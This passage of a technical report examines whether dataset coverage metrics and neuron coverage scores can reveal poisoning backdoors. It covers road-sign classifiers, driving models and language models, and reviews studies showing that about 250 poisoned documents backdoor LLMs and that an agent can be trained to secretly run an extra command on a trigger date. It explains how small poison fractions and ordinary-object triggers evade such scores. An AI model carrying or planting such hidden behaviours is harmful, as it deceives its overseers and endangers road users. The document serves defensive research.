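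The poison is easier to detect in a rare cell. If the same 250 images were in a cell with an expected share of one in 500, the statistic would rise by about 31 instead of 1.9, and the test would reject the dataset about nine times out of ten. The total variation distance would still change by only 0.00025. But developers often collect extra images of rare conditions, as in the Warwick suite. If they had already increased such a cell from 2,000 images to 2,800, another 250 would not look suspicious.

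A very large dataset is also likely to fail a chi-square test for harmless reasons. In a million images, a cell with 32,000 images instead of the expected 31,250, an excess of 2.4%, adds about 19 to the statistic, which is usually enough to push it over the threshold. Expected proportions from traffic surveys and expert judgement are unlikely to be that accurate. Developers may therefore prefer to set a tolerance for the distance itself, such as a total variation distance of 0.05, which could hide up to 50,000 poisoned images.

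### Why the poison is still detectable in principle

Data can contain enough evidence of poisoning even when the distance is small, depending on which events the developers compare. A change of 250 images is well within the random variation in the count of a common event but far exceeds the variation in the count of a rare one.

| Event | Clean images expected per million | Typical random variation | Excess caused by the poison | Excess ÷ variation |
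|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 32 cells | 31,250 | 174 | 242 | 1.4 |
| The label "speed limit" | 100,000 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 |
| A yellow sticker on the sign | 10 | 3.2 | 250 | 79 |

If developers counted yellow stickers, chance could not explain the 250 extra ones, even if they searched a million different events for anything unusual. So many comparisons would produce some large differences by chance, so developers would have to require an excess of about five times the random variation instead of two, but the excess of stickers is 79 times the random variation. The total variation distance would still be only about 0.00025 with stickers among the events, so a tolerance on that distance would miss them.

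An experiment with language models supports the point that poisoned data contains evidence of the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger is a set of one to ten strings that must all appear in the input. The researchers gave attackers and defenders between 30 and 10,000 examples each, increasing the number roughly threefold at each step. They then compared how many examples the attackers needed to install the backdoor with how many the defenders needed to learn to recognise the trigger. For every trigger size, the typical numbers were the same or one step apart, and the attackers never needed more examples than the defenders. But the defenders had labelled examples to learn from, while a developer with an ordinary dataset does not know which images to label.

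### How many poisoned samples a backdoor needs

How much a representativeness score moves depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned, but whether the backdoor works may depend mainly on the number of poisoned samples. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which reports the largest experiments so far on poisoning language models during pretraining.

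The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models trained on more clean data. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in which a trigger phrase came before random text. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and repeated every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

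The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 for models of every size. The researchers measured the outcome by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. They treated a rise of 50 after the trigger as a clear sign of success, and the rises at the end of training were above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

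The backdoors varied in strength across models, according to Anthropic's account of the study. With 250 documents, the rise was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the others. With 500 documents, the four models ended close together.

Souly and colleagues then continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to test a different behaviour, a switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and the share had little effect. Concentrating many poisoned samples in the same training step made the attack less efficient, possibly because the model had fewer steps in which to learn the behaviour.

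They found much the same in fine-tuning, a shorter training stage after pretraining. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if the trigger was present, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the number of poisoned samples needed. In a similar test, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when the trigger was present, and 50 to 90 poisoned samples gave an attack success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

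In the formulas Souly and colleagues fitted to their results, the number of poisoned samples needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size in fine-tuning, and did not grow in pretraining. In the formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the number needed for an 80% success rate by only about five. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results. Training settings mattered much more than dataset size. In one set of runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far the model changes at each step, raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

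The experiments were limited to simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoors also weakened when the researchers trained the models further. Fine-tuning a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo model on 100 German questions with English answers brought the attack success rate below 30%, and the same kind of training reduced it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites the study as evidence that poisoned behaviour survives later training, but these results are evidence against that.

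### Later evidence on count and share

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested a more complex behaviour, in which an AI agent secretly runs an extra command when it sees a certain date. They varied the number of poisoned and clean conversations separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but the attack needed many more of them. It never worked with fewer than 750, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it did not succeed often until there were about 1,000.

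This is limited evidence about tiny shares, because the largest clean dataset had only 3,181 conversations and the poisoned share was at least 19% in every successful run. A change that large would be obvious in any comparison of proportions that included the date. Near the minimum number of poisoned examples, the outcome also depended on chance. Four runs with the same data and almost the same training loss had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

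*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for why poisoning a small share of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. It analyses a model with a single artificial neuron and calculates how strong a trigger must be for a given poison fraction. Reducing the poison fraction by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong if the model cannot learn new features, but only about three times as strong if it can. Experiments on three standard sets of small images showed the same advantage for networks that learn features. Clean accuracy barely changes in either case, because the loss depends on the square of the poison fraction.

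In this theory, a fixed number of poisoned images would eventually need a stronger trigger to stay equally effective as the dataset grew. That is one reason for caution about applying the results from language models to road-sign classifiers. Another is that, in the language-model experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), sensitivity to poisoning depended on model size and on how far training had progressed.

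The share of poisoned data seems to matter more when the attacker wants to influence all of a model's answers and uses no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on data with inserted comments that favoured one entity over another. A clean version of the smallest model, which has 65 million parameters, preferred the favoured entity 55.3% of the time. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised this by 3 percentage points, and poisoning 0.1% raised it by 18.6 points. Later instruction training reduced the effect, especially in larger models. The experiment does not fully separate share from count, because a higher share also meant more poisoned text.

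### Larger datasets make the score less sensitive

If a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples, representativeness scores get worse at revealing it as datasets grow. The change in total variation distance is proportional to the poison fraction, so it becomes ten times smaller when the dataset is ten times larger. Sampling noise falls only by a factof about three, the square root of ten. The table shows the change and the noise for 250 poisoned images in one of 32 equally common cells.

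| Images in the dataset | Poison fraction | Change in total variation distance | Average distance from sampling alone | Rise in chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.024 | 0.022 | 194 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.0024 | 0.0070 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.00024 | 0.0022 | 1.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0025% | 0.000024 | 0.00070 | 0.19 |

The chi-square test would certainly reject the dataset at 10,000 images and would do so more often than not at 100,000, but at ten million it would perform no better than chance. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the same 250 documents installed a backdoor in both the smallest and the largest model, although they could change any comparison of token proportions by at most 0.000035 for the smallest and 0.0000016 for the largest.

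These effects are calculated rather than measured. Souly and colleagues judged the attacks by the behaviour of the trained models and did not calculate distribution distances for the poisoned datasets. The Warwick group calculated distances for a dataset without poison. The upper limits hold for any dataset, but an experiment could show how large ordinary sampling noise is in real driving data. Images in such data often come from the same journey and resemble each other more than independent images do, so the noise is probably larger than in the table and the poison even harder to detect.

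A test for the right event also weakens as the dataset grows, but much more slowly. In ten million images, developers would expect about 100 ordinary yellow stickers, and 250 more would be 25 times the typical random variation. In a billion images, they would expect about 10,000, and the 250 poisoned ones would be only 2.5 times the typical random variation. A developer who was also checking thousands of other objects would have no reason to notice them.

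## Triggers that are not recorded, and triggers made of ordinary objects

A dataset score can miss a backdoor even when the attacker poisons a large share of the data. The developers may not have recorded any attribute that the trigger changes, or the trigger may be an ordinary object that belongs in the ODD and appears about as often as expected.

### When the trigger changes no recorded attribute

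A completeness or representativeness score based on cells depends only on how many images each cell contains. Write a(x) for the cell of image x, and t(x) for the same image after the attacker has added the trigger. If the trigger changes no recorded attribute, then:

a(t(x)) = a(x) for every image x

Each altered image stays in its cell, so the cell counts don't change, and neither does any metric calculated from them, including t-way coverage, total variation distance, the chi-square statistic and the reverse set difference. An attacker could put a yellow sticker on 250 signs or on half a million without changing a score based on weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed.

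If the attacker adds images instead of altering existing ones, the counts rise, but the score changes only as much as it would if the added images had no stickers.

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested a trigger made of ordinary objects on software that finds lane boundaries in camera images. The trigger was two traffic cones in an arrangement that the researchers had not found in common traffic datasets. They altered 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public dataset, and trained four types of lane detector. With 20 altered images, the cones turned the predicted direction of travel by 16 to 25 degrees on average, compared with 1 to 3 degrees for models trained on clean data. On images without the cones, the poisoned models were about as accurate as the clean ones.

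The cones do not change the weather, the road type or the time of day, so a score based on those attributes would be the same before and after poisoning. A developer who recorded whether each image contains a traffic cone would group the poisoned images with images of ordinary roadworks.

Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the stored images showed no cones. The cones appeared only when the training software scaled the images down to the network's input size. Models trained on these images were wrong by 21 to 35 degrees when the cones were on the road. Developers who record attributes from the stored files would miss this trigger even if they had an attribute for that exact arrangement of cones. They would have to record attributes from the scaled images or compare each image before and after scaling. Han and colleagues suggest the comparison as a defence.

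### Recording the sticker as an attribute

Developers who recorded yellow stickers in the road-sign dataset would find 260, when they would expect about 10. A chi-square test with two cells, sticker and no sticker, would give a statistic of about 6,250, against a significance threshold of about 3.8.

A rough estimate of the expected number is enough. Traffic surveys do not count stickers on signs, so developers would have to estimate the rate from images they trust. A trusted sample of 100,000 images might contain one sticker. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would then run from less than one to about 56 per million, and 260 is still far above that range.

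But the attribute has to be specific. Suppose the developers recorded only whether a sign is dirty, damaged or partly covered, which is true of one sign in 100. They would expect 10,000 such images and find about 10,250. The excess is only 2.5 times the typical random variation, and to recognise it they would need to know the expected share to within about 2% of its value. An estimate such as "about one sign in 100" is much rougher than that.

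### Whether an ODD would mention stickers

ODD taxonomies list the conditions that designers think a system must handle. The ODD definition in SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation, includes "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". An entry for stickers on signs could fit this definition, but someone would first have to decide that stickers matter for driving.

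*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026), a doctoral proposal, describes how engineers could derive a list of attributes from an ODD. They first describe the ODD in plain language and identify its dimensions, such as road type, weather and the presence of other vehicles. Then they write it formally as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's own motion, other moving objects and the environment, such as the light level and type of area. They match every sample to the scenarios and check that each scenario has data, that it has enough, and that the distribution is unbiased. A sticker on a sign would not change the result of any of these checks.

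In the last step of the procedure, engineers discard samples they do not need for the ODD. If they cut the road-sign dataset to a tenth of its size, about 25 of the 250 poisoned images would remain, and the poison fraction would stay the same. Those 25 images might be too few to install the backdoor, but that would only be a side effect of saving computing time.

A general taxonomy such as ISO 34503 has the same difficulty. It would need an entry for yellow stickers and for every other object an attacker might choose. The attacker can also read the published taxonomy and choose an object it omits.

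*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* sets requirements at the level of images, which is closer to what the network receives. For software that finds runways in images during landing, it defines one ODD for the system and another for the images, and translates the system's constraints into image properties that developers can check. But these properties still come from what the landing system must handle, so an object that no constraint covers would not get a requirement.

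General data-quality standards do not fill this gap either. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a report with 18 metrics for data intended for AI. According to Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, they measure correctness, completeness, usability, fairness across groups, and privacy protection. The metric closest to a check for planted samples covers documentation that traces data back to their source.

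### Ordinary objects with the wrong labels

Yellow stickers on road signs are rare, so recording them exposes the attack. An attacker could use something more common as the trigger. In their survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) call a trigger semantic if it is a meaningful part of the sample itself, such as an object in the scene.

Suppose the developers of the road-sign dataset record whether a parked bicycle is next to the sign. In a clean dataset of a million images, 2,500 show a bicycle, as expected. Bicycles are equally common next to all ten kinds of sign, so 250 of these images show stop signs. The attacker relabels those 250 images from "stop" to "speed limit", without adding images or changing pixels.

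| Images | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| With a bicycle | 2,500 (0.25%) | 2,500 (0.25%) |
| Labelled "speed limit" | 100,000 (10%) | 100,250 (10.025%) |
| Labelled "stop" | 100,000 (10%) | 99,750 (9.975%) |
| With a bicycle and labelled "speed limit" | 250 (0.025%) | 500 (0.05%) |
| With a bicycle and labelled "stop" | 250 (0.025%) | 0 |

The share of images with bicycles is unchanged, and the label shares have barely changed. In a random sample of a million images, the count for one label typically varies by about 300, which is more than the 250 relabelled images. A chi-square test on the ten labels would give 1.25, well below the threshold of about 17. A developer who checked the proportions of objects and labels separately would find nothing wrong.

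The attack is visible only in how often an object and a label occur together (their joint proportion). Developers cannot work this out from the separate proportions of objects and labels, because two datasets can contain the same share of bicycles and the same share of every label but pair them differently.

Calculating a distance over the joint cells is not enough, because the total variation distance is again only 0.00025. Developers have to look at individual combinations. They would expect 250 images with a bicycle and the label "speed limit", with a typical variation of about 16, but would find 500.

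A completeness score can fall in this example if the developers include both the bicycle and the label. The five scene attributes, the bicycle and the ten labels give 640 cells, and each cell with a bicycle contains about eight images before the attack. The attacker relabels every image of a stop sign with a bicycle, which empties 32 cells and lowers the score to 608 of 640, or 95%. If the attacker relabelled only half of them, about four images per cell would remain and the score would stay close to 100%, although the remaining correct labels would weaken the backdoor.

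### Experiments with everyday photographs

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) showed in *Clean-Image Backdoor* that an attacker can install a backdoor by changing only labels. They assumed that the attacker works for an annotation company and cannot alter the images. The models were multi-label classifiers, which list every object in a photograph.

In COCO, a public dataset of everyday scenes, the trigger was the combination of a person, a car and a traffic light. The researchers removed "traffic light" from the annotations of images that contained all three, about 1.5% of the training set. They then tested two types of poisoned model on images with this combination that a clean model had labelled correctly. The models missed the traffic light in 89% and 96% of these images. Average precision on ordinary images fell by no more than half a percentage point.

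The experiment doesn't alter the images, so any score that describes only the images stays the same. In the annotations, however, the share of images labelled "traffic light" falls by 1.5 percentage points, a much larger change than in the bicycle example. The combination of person, car and traffic light also disappears from the annotations, although it is common in street scenes. Developers who compared the annotations with a trusted set of similar scenes would find that this combination is missing.

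Chen and colleagues also compared triggers of two to six object classes, with 280 poisoned images each, or 0.35% of the training set. The attack worked less well with more classes. This helps developers, because counting combinations of two or three objects takes much less computation than counting combinations of six. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) extended this label-only attack to classifiers that give one label per image.

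*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) looked for triggers that were already in public photographs. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), used seven common objects as triggers, which took a lot of work to photograph. The 2022 study searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear with many others, and found several, including jeans, chairs and wheels. The researchers relabelled photographs containing these objects and trained models on ten classes, with poisoned images making up 20% of the data.

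With the triggers from Open Images, the models gave the attacker's label to 68% of the photographs containing the trigger. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. If the clean images were spread evenly over the ten classes, the attack would raise the target label's share of the dataset from 10% to about 28%, which any count of labels would reveal. The study shows that ordinary objects can work as triggers, but not that they work at small poison fractions.

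Wenger and colleagues excluded objects such as human hands because they are so common that they would activate the backdoor by accident. Any ordinary trigger has this drawback to some degree. In the bicycle example, a test set of 100,000 images would contain about 25 stop signs with a bicycle. If the model misclassified all of them, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.025 percentage points, but the model would be wrong on 10% of the 250 test images with a bicycle.

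The pairwise evaluation in EASA's objective LM-16 could therefore expose the backdoor if the bicycle is one of the ODD parameters and the test labels are correct. If the attacker had relabelled the test images in the same way, the model's wrong answers would match the wrong labels and count as correct.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, added pictures of hats to ImageNet photographs of cats without changing the labels. The trained model then tended to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a photograph of something else. Clean data can contain similar links between objects and labels. The same researchers found that a small picture of a tennis ball could make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball" even though its training data had not been poisoned. Other researchers had found that adding antlers to a picture made models trained on CIFAR-10, a set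 of small images, more likely to answer "deer".

### Experiments with driving data

Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, attacked a world model, which predicts the next frames of a driving video so that a planner can react to them. They trained it on eight-frame clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, to predict the last four frames from the first four. In some clips, they inserted the trigger, an oncoming delivery rider in yellow, into the first four frames. They left the last four frames unchanged, so the model learned to predict that this rider disappears.

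When 2.5% of the clips were poisoned, the rider was missing from all four predicted frames in 86.2% of tests. When 5% were poisoned, this rose to 92.5%, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on clean clips. The planner was trained only on clean driving data, but it failed to slow down or yield in 90.3% of tests with the 5% model, compared with 17.5% with the clean model. On ordinary clips, the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one.

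Inserting the rider does not change a clip's weather, road type or time of day, and the researchers used clips from varied driving conditions. A score based on those attributes would stay the same even with 5% of clips poisoned, which is 200 times the fraction in the road-sign dataset. If the developers recorded riders, they might notice that the share of clips with one was up to five percentage points higher. But they could also welcome the increase as better coverage of vulnerable road users.

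The link between the two halves of the clip reveals the attack. To find it, developers would have to record whether a road user in one frame is still there, or has plausibly left, in the next. A test with ordinary riders might also have raised suspicion, because a rider in blue disappeared in 34.2% of tests. Shuai and colleagues tested one system with one trigger and did not measure collisions in a simulation or on the road.

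Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about camera images. The backdoor activated only when the scene contained graffiti and the question was in a different language from the rest of the dataset. Averaged over poison fractions of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, the attack success rate was 86.7% for the smaller model and 90% for the larger. The models almost never gave the attacker's answer without the trigger. Graffiti is normal in a city. Questions in a second language would stand out in an English dataset if developers recorded the language, but developers who record only image attributes would miss them.

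Other triggers needed a much larger share of the data. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the trigger was a faint reflection of an object, such as a bicycle, in the camera image. In one setting, the attack success rate was 2.87% with 5% of the data poisoned and 70.92% with 20%. A developer would probably notice poisoning in a fifth of the dataset, although a score based on weather and road type would still not change.

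*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) used five everyday objects as triggers, including a traffic cone, a football and a red balloon. Its tests with real photographs used only 25 images each for the cone and the football, and 100 for the balloon.

| Study | Trigger | Poison fraction | Result on inputs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | two traffic cones in an unusual arrangement | 0.6% to 2.8% | predicted direction wrong by 16 to 26 degrees |
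| Chen and colleagues, COCO | person, car and traffic light | 1.5% | traffic light missed in 89% to 96% of images |
| Shuai and colleagues | delivery rider in yellow | 2.5% and 5% | rider missing from the prediction in 86% and 93% of tests |
| Wang and colleagues | graffiti and a question in another language | 2.5% to 10% | 87% to 90% success on average |
| *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack* | reflection of an object | 5% and 20% | 3% and 71% success in one setting |
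| Wenger and colleagues, Open Images | jeans, a chair or a wheel | 20% | 68% success |

The smallest poison fraction in these experiments is 0.35%, which Chen and colleagues used to compare triggers. That is 14 times the fraction in the road-sign dataset. In language models, a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples is enough, which suggests that ordinary triggers could also work at smaller fractions in larger image datasets, but these experiments do not test that. The experiments also measured how well the backdoors worked, not how coverage or representativeness scores changed, so the effects on the scores are deduced from the experimental designs.

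### Learned features instead of a list of attributes

Developers could avoid listing attributes by comparing features that a neural network extracts from the images. But the upper limit on MMD still applies, so 250 poisoned images in a million barely change the distance between whole datasets, even if the features clearly separate them from the rest.

Several backdoor defences therefore use learned features to find individual suspicious images. Activation clustering, for example, divides all the training images with one label into two groups based on the trained network's internal responses to them. If the label is the attacker's target, the poisoned images should form a small group. Chen and colleagues tried this on a version of their attack in which the model reports a truck that is not there. The two groups contained 56% and 44% of the images, so neither looked like a small set of poisoned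 samples.

Wenger and colleagues tested four defences against backdoors triggered by ordinary objects. Activation clustering found about 10% of the poisoned images. Spectral signatures, which looks for outliers in the learned features, found 65%, but removing the images it flagged and retraining the model reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average. STRIP, which EASA suggests for checking a finished model, found 4%. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model, identified the target label in 16% of the models.

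Khaddaj and colleagues attribute results like these to the assumptions behind each method. Methods that search for outliers assume that poisoned and clean images are separable in the learned features, and an attacker who knows this can design an attack that violates the assumption. An ordinary object with a false label may violate it even without such a design, because the network has already learned from clean images what the object looks like. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without some assumption about the data or the attack, a trigger cannot be distinguished from any other feature.

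Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, because otherwise some other feature would make a better trigger. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output for images with that feature changes when the training data includes one more such image. To illustrate the measure, they put a red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical detection method approximates this calculation and worked against a range of standard attacks. It still involves training models on the suspect data, whereas developers can calculate a coverage score before training.

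## Coverage measured inside the trained network

Other coverage scores describe the trained network instead of the data. Testers run a set of inputs through the network and record which neurons respond, how strongly, and in what combinations. Nobody has to list attributes in advance, so in principle these scores could register a sticker or a pair of traffic cones that no ODD mentions.

Coverage comes from software testing, where engineers measure the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests execute. These measures do not carry over directly to neural networks, which run the same calculations on every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% on the classical measures. Coverage scores for neural networks are therefore based on the values that the neurons produce.

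### What the scores count

A neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number, its activation. All the scores have the same form:

coverage = conditions that at least one test input meets ÷ all conditions

They differ in the conditions. The table's example neuron had activations from −1 to 4 on the training images. The last column gives results from *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) for LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, on the 10,000 standard MNIST test images.

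| Score | Conditions for this neuron | Coverage on LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | an image takes it above 0.5 | 74.0% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 10 | images reach each of ten sections, each 0.5 wide | 90.7% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | one image takes it above 4 and another below −1 | 0.6% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | an image takes it above 4 | 1.2% |
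| Top-k coverage, k = 10 | it is among the ten most active neurons in its layer for some image | 82.4% |

The boundary scores are low because the test images closely resemble the training images and rarely push a neuron outside its earlier range.

The remaining score adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires engineers testing high-integrity software to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In a network, the neurons of one layer are the conditions and a neuron in the next layer is the decision. Two images cover a pair of neurons if the first neuron changes between them, the rest of its layer does not, and the neuron in the next layer also changes. The change in each neuron of the pair can be in sign or in value, which gives four variants. LeNet-5 scored between 8% and 15% on them.

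### Why a trigger might show up

If a network gives a different answer when a trigger is present, some of its activations must differ too. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) examined this in an agent that moves through MiniGrid, a simple grid world. Some neurons had clearly different activations when the trigger was in view than when the agent's goal was, while others had much the same activations in both cases.

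A difference in activations does not always raise coverage. The score rises only if a triggered image puts a neuron's activation in a range that no other test image has reached. If a yellow sticker produces an unusual combination of individually ordinary activations, scores that treat neurons one at a time will not change.

### A direct test on handwritten digits

In 2022, Usman and colleagues tested these scores against a backdoor, noting that earlier evaluations had not considered poisoning. They put a small white square in the bottom right corner of 600 (1%) of the 60,000 MNIST training images. The backdoor was meant to make the network answer "7" for any image with the square. The trained network correctly classified 98.6% of clean test images, but only 10.4% of images with the square. About a tenth of the digits are sevens, for which "7" is the correct answer anyway, so the backdoor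 worked almost every time.

The researchers then built test sets of 1,000 images. The baseline set contained only clean images, and in the others they replaced 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of the clean images with triggered ones. They calculated the scores in 14 configurations for each set and averaged the results over five runs.

| As the triggered share rose from 0% to 10% | Configurations |
|---|---|
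| Coverage rose | k-multisection (k = 10 and k = 1,000), boundary, strong activation, top-k (k = 1,000) |
| Coverage fell | top-k (k = 10), neuron coverage (threshold 0.5), two MC/DC variants |
| Coverage stayed at 100% | neuron coverage (threshold 0), one MC/DC variant |
| Coverage stayed at 0% | one MC/DC variant |
| Coverage stayed almost the same | neuron coverage (thresholds 0.2 and 0.75) |

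These scores could fall because the researchers replaced clean images with triggered ones, which removed the coverage the clean images contributed. Adding the triggered images instead could not have lowered any of the scores, for the same reason that added samples cannot lower a completeness score.

In a similar experiment with adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead the network, coverage scores rose in ten of the 14 configurations. So the scores were less sensitive to the backdoor than to the kind of error researchers usually test them on.

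One of the five rising configurations, top-k coverage, is also doubtful. A neuron among the ten most active in its layer is also among the 1,000 most active, so top-k coverage cannot fall as k increases. But in the standard results for LeNet-5 it falls from 82.4% to 4.9%, so the tool apparently doesn't calculate top-k coverage as defined. The other four configurations all depend on the range of activations in the training data.

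### How large the increases were

Usman and colleagues rescaled each score before plotting it:

rescaled score = (coverage of the set − coverage of the clean set) ÷ (largest difference − smallest difference)

The denominator uses the differences between each test set and the clean one. A steadily rising score therefore ends at 1 whether it rose from 10% to 40% or from 60.0% to 60.2%. The plots show which scores changed, but not whether a tester would notice the change.

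The published counts give an upper limit for two of them. With 10% triggered images, the average neuron exceeded its upper bound on 0.07 images. Because a neuron needs at least one such image to count as covered, strong activation coverage cannot have been above about 7%. The same reasoning puts boundary coverage at about 3% or less. On the clean set, both were below 0.5%. (The counts for the other single-neuron scores are less useful. None exceeds 255, even with 1,000 images, so the tool's counters probably overflow.)

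The experiment also lacked a control, which would have been an unpoisoned network run on the same test sets. MNIST digits are white on black and the corners are normally empty, so a white square in a corner is new to any network trained on clean digits and might have raised coverage even without a backdoor.

### Which images set the ranges

For the ordinary test sets, Usman and colleagues took the activation ranges from each network's training set. They do not say whether they included the 600 triggered training images when computing the poisoned network's ranges, and the boundary scores depend on this.

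If the ranges had been set using data that included the 600 triggered images, each neuron's upper bound would have been at least as high as its highest activation on those images. Another triggered image of the same kind would exceed that activation only about once in 601 cases, so any one neuron would be expected to exceed its bound on at most about 0.17 of the 100 triggered images in the last test set. In the experiment, the most affected neuron exceeded its bound on about 65 images, compared with one image in the clean set. The ranges therefore almost certainly came from data without the trigger.

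A developer with a poisoned dataset either lacks such data or does not know which part of the dataset it is. If the developer sets the ranges from the full training set, the ranges already include the trigger's activations, so triggered test images would hardly raise the boundary scores.

The k-multisection score would behave differently. Suppose the neuron in the example above stays between −1 and 4 on clean images but reaches 9 on poisoned ones. Its range of −1 to 9 divides into ten sections, each 1 wide, and clean test images reach only the lower five. The developer could look up which training images reached the other five, much as a reverse set difference leads to particular images. Usman and colleagues did not try this, and ordinary outliers also leave sections empty. On an unpoisoned LeNet-5, the standard test images missed 9% of the sections with k = 10 and 41% with k = 1,000.

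### What a tester without the trigger would see

The researchers knew the trigger and added it to the test sets themselves. Anyone who can do that does not need a coverage score, because accuracy is enough. Accuracy fell from 98.5% on the clean set to 97.7% with ten triggered images and 89.6% with 100.

A tester who does not know the trigger has only the clean baseline. In the road-sign example, a test set of 100,000 images would contain one yellow sticker on average. That image could add at most one new section per neuron to a k-multisection score, and an image with strong glare could do the same. Since each condition counts only once, the score would be the same whether one image or 250 met it.

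Running the training data through the network avoids this problem, because that data includes the poisoned images. But the data used to set each neuron's range, from its lowest to its highest activation, also includes them, and a section of that range counts as covered if any training image reaches it. As with cells, the developer would have to look at how many images reach each section, and which ones, instead of at the score.

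### Later evaluations

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that most studies judge a coverage score by its response to adversarial examples. They object that a test set's coverage is not the same as its ability to reveal faults. A test set made up only of edge cases may find many errors but have low coverage, because it leaves most of the network's normal behaviour untested.

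Kim and colleagues examined Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 score that measures how widely the activations in each layer spread and how they vary together, without using thresholds or sections. A few extreme values can change such a score. If a trigger moved one neuron by 20 standard deviations, 250 poisoned images in a million would raise that neuron's variance by about 10%. However, NLC averages over all pairs of neurons in a layer and then adds up the layers, and one layer dominated the total in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

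NLC can also fall when testers add inputs. Two inputs with activations of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The original NLC procedure updates the score only when it increases, but this makes the score depend on the order of the inputs. Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42% between orders. A developer who compares scores before and after adding a supplier's data could not tell whether a change of that size came from the new data or from a different input order.

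Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, measured how several coverage scores responded to errors and input diversity in language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They did not set out to test backdoors. Coverage usually rose with diversity, in 26 of 33 configurations for one measure and 30 of 33 for another. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Most of the increase came from the inputs being new, which may also explain the white square.

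### Searching for the trigger along paths

Testers can use the network's internals to search for a triggered input instead of waiting for one. *CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts with a few clean images, or even random noise, and looks for the neurons that most influence the network's answer. It measures each neuron's contribution by how much the network's error changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly, then links the three neurons with the largest contributions in each layer to form a path through the network.

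In a preliminary test on a small network, the researchers replaced the strongest path for an image's own class with the one for another class. The network then classified between 86% and 97% of 500 images as the other class.

To find a backdoor, the method repeatedly changes the path to increase the contributions. In a poisoned network, the paths from different starting images gradually become alike and approach the path that real triggered images activate. The method then works backwards from this path to calculate a pixel pattern that would activate it, and adds the pattern to the starting images. If the network gives more than half of the altered images the same label, the method reports a backdoor targeting that label.

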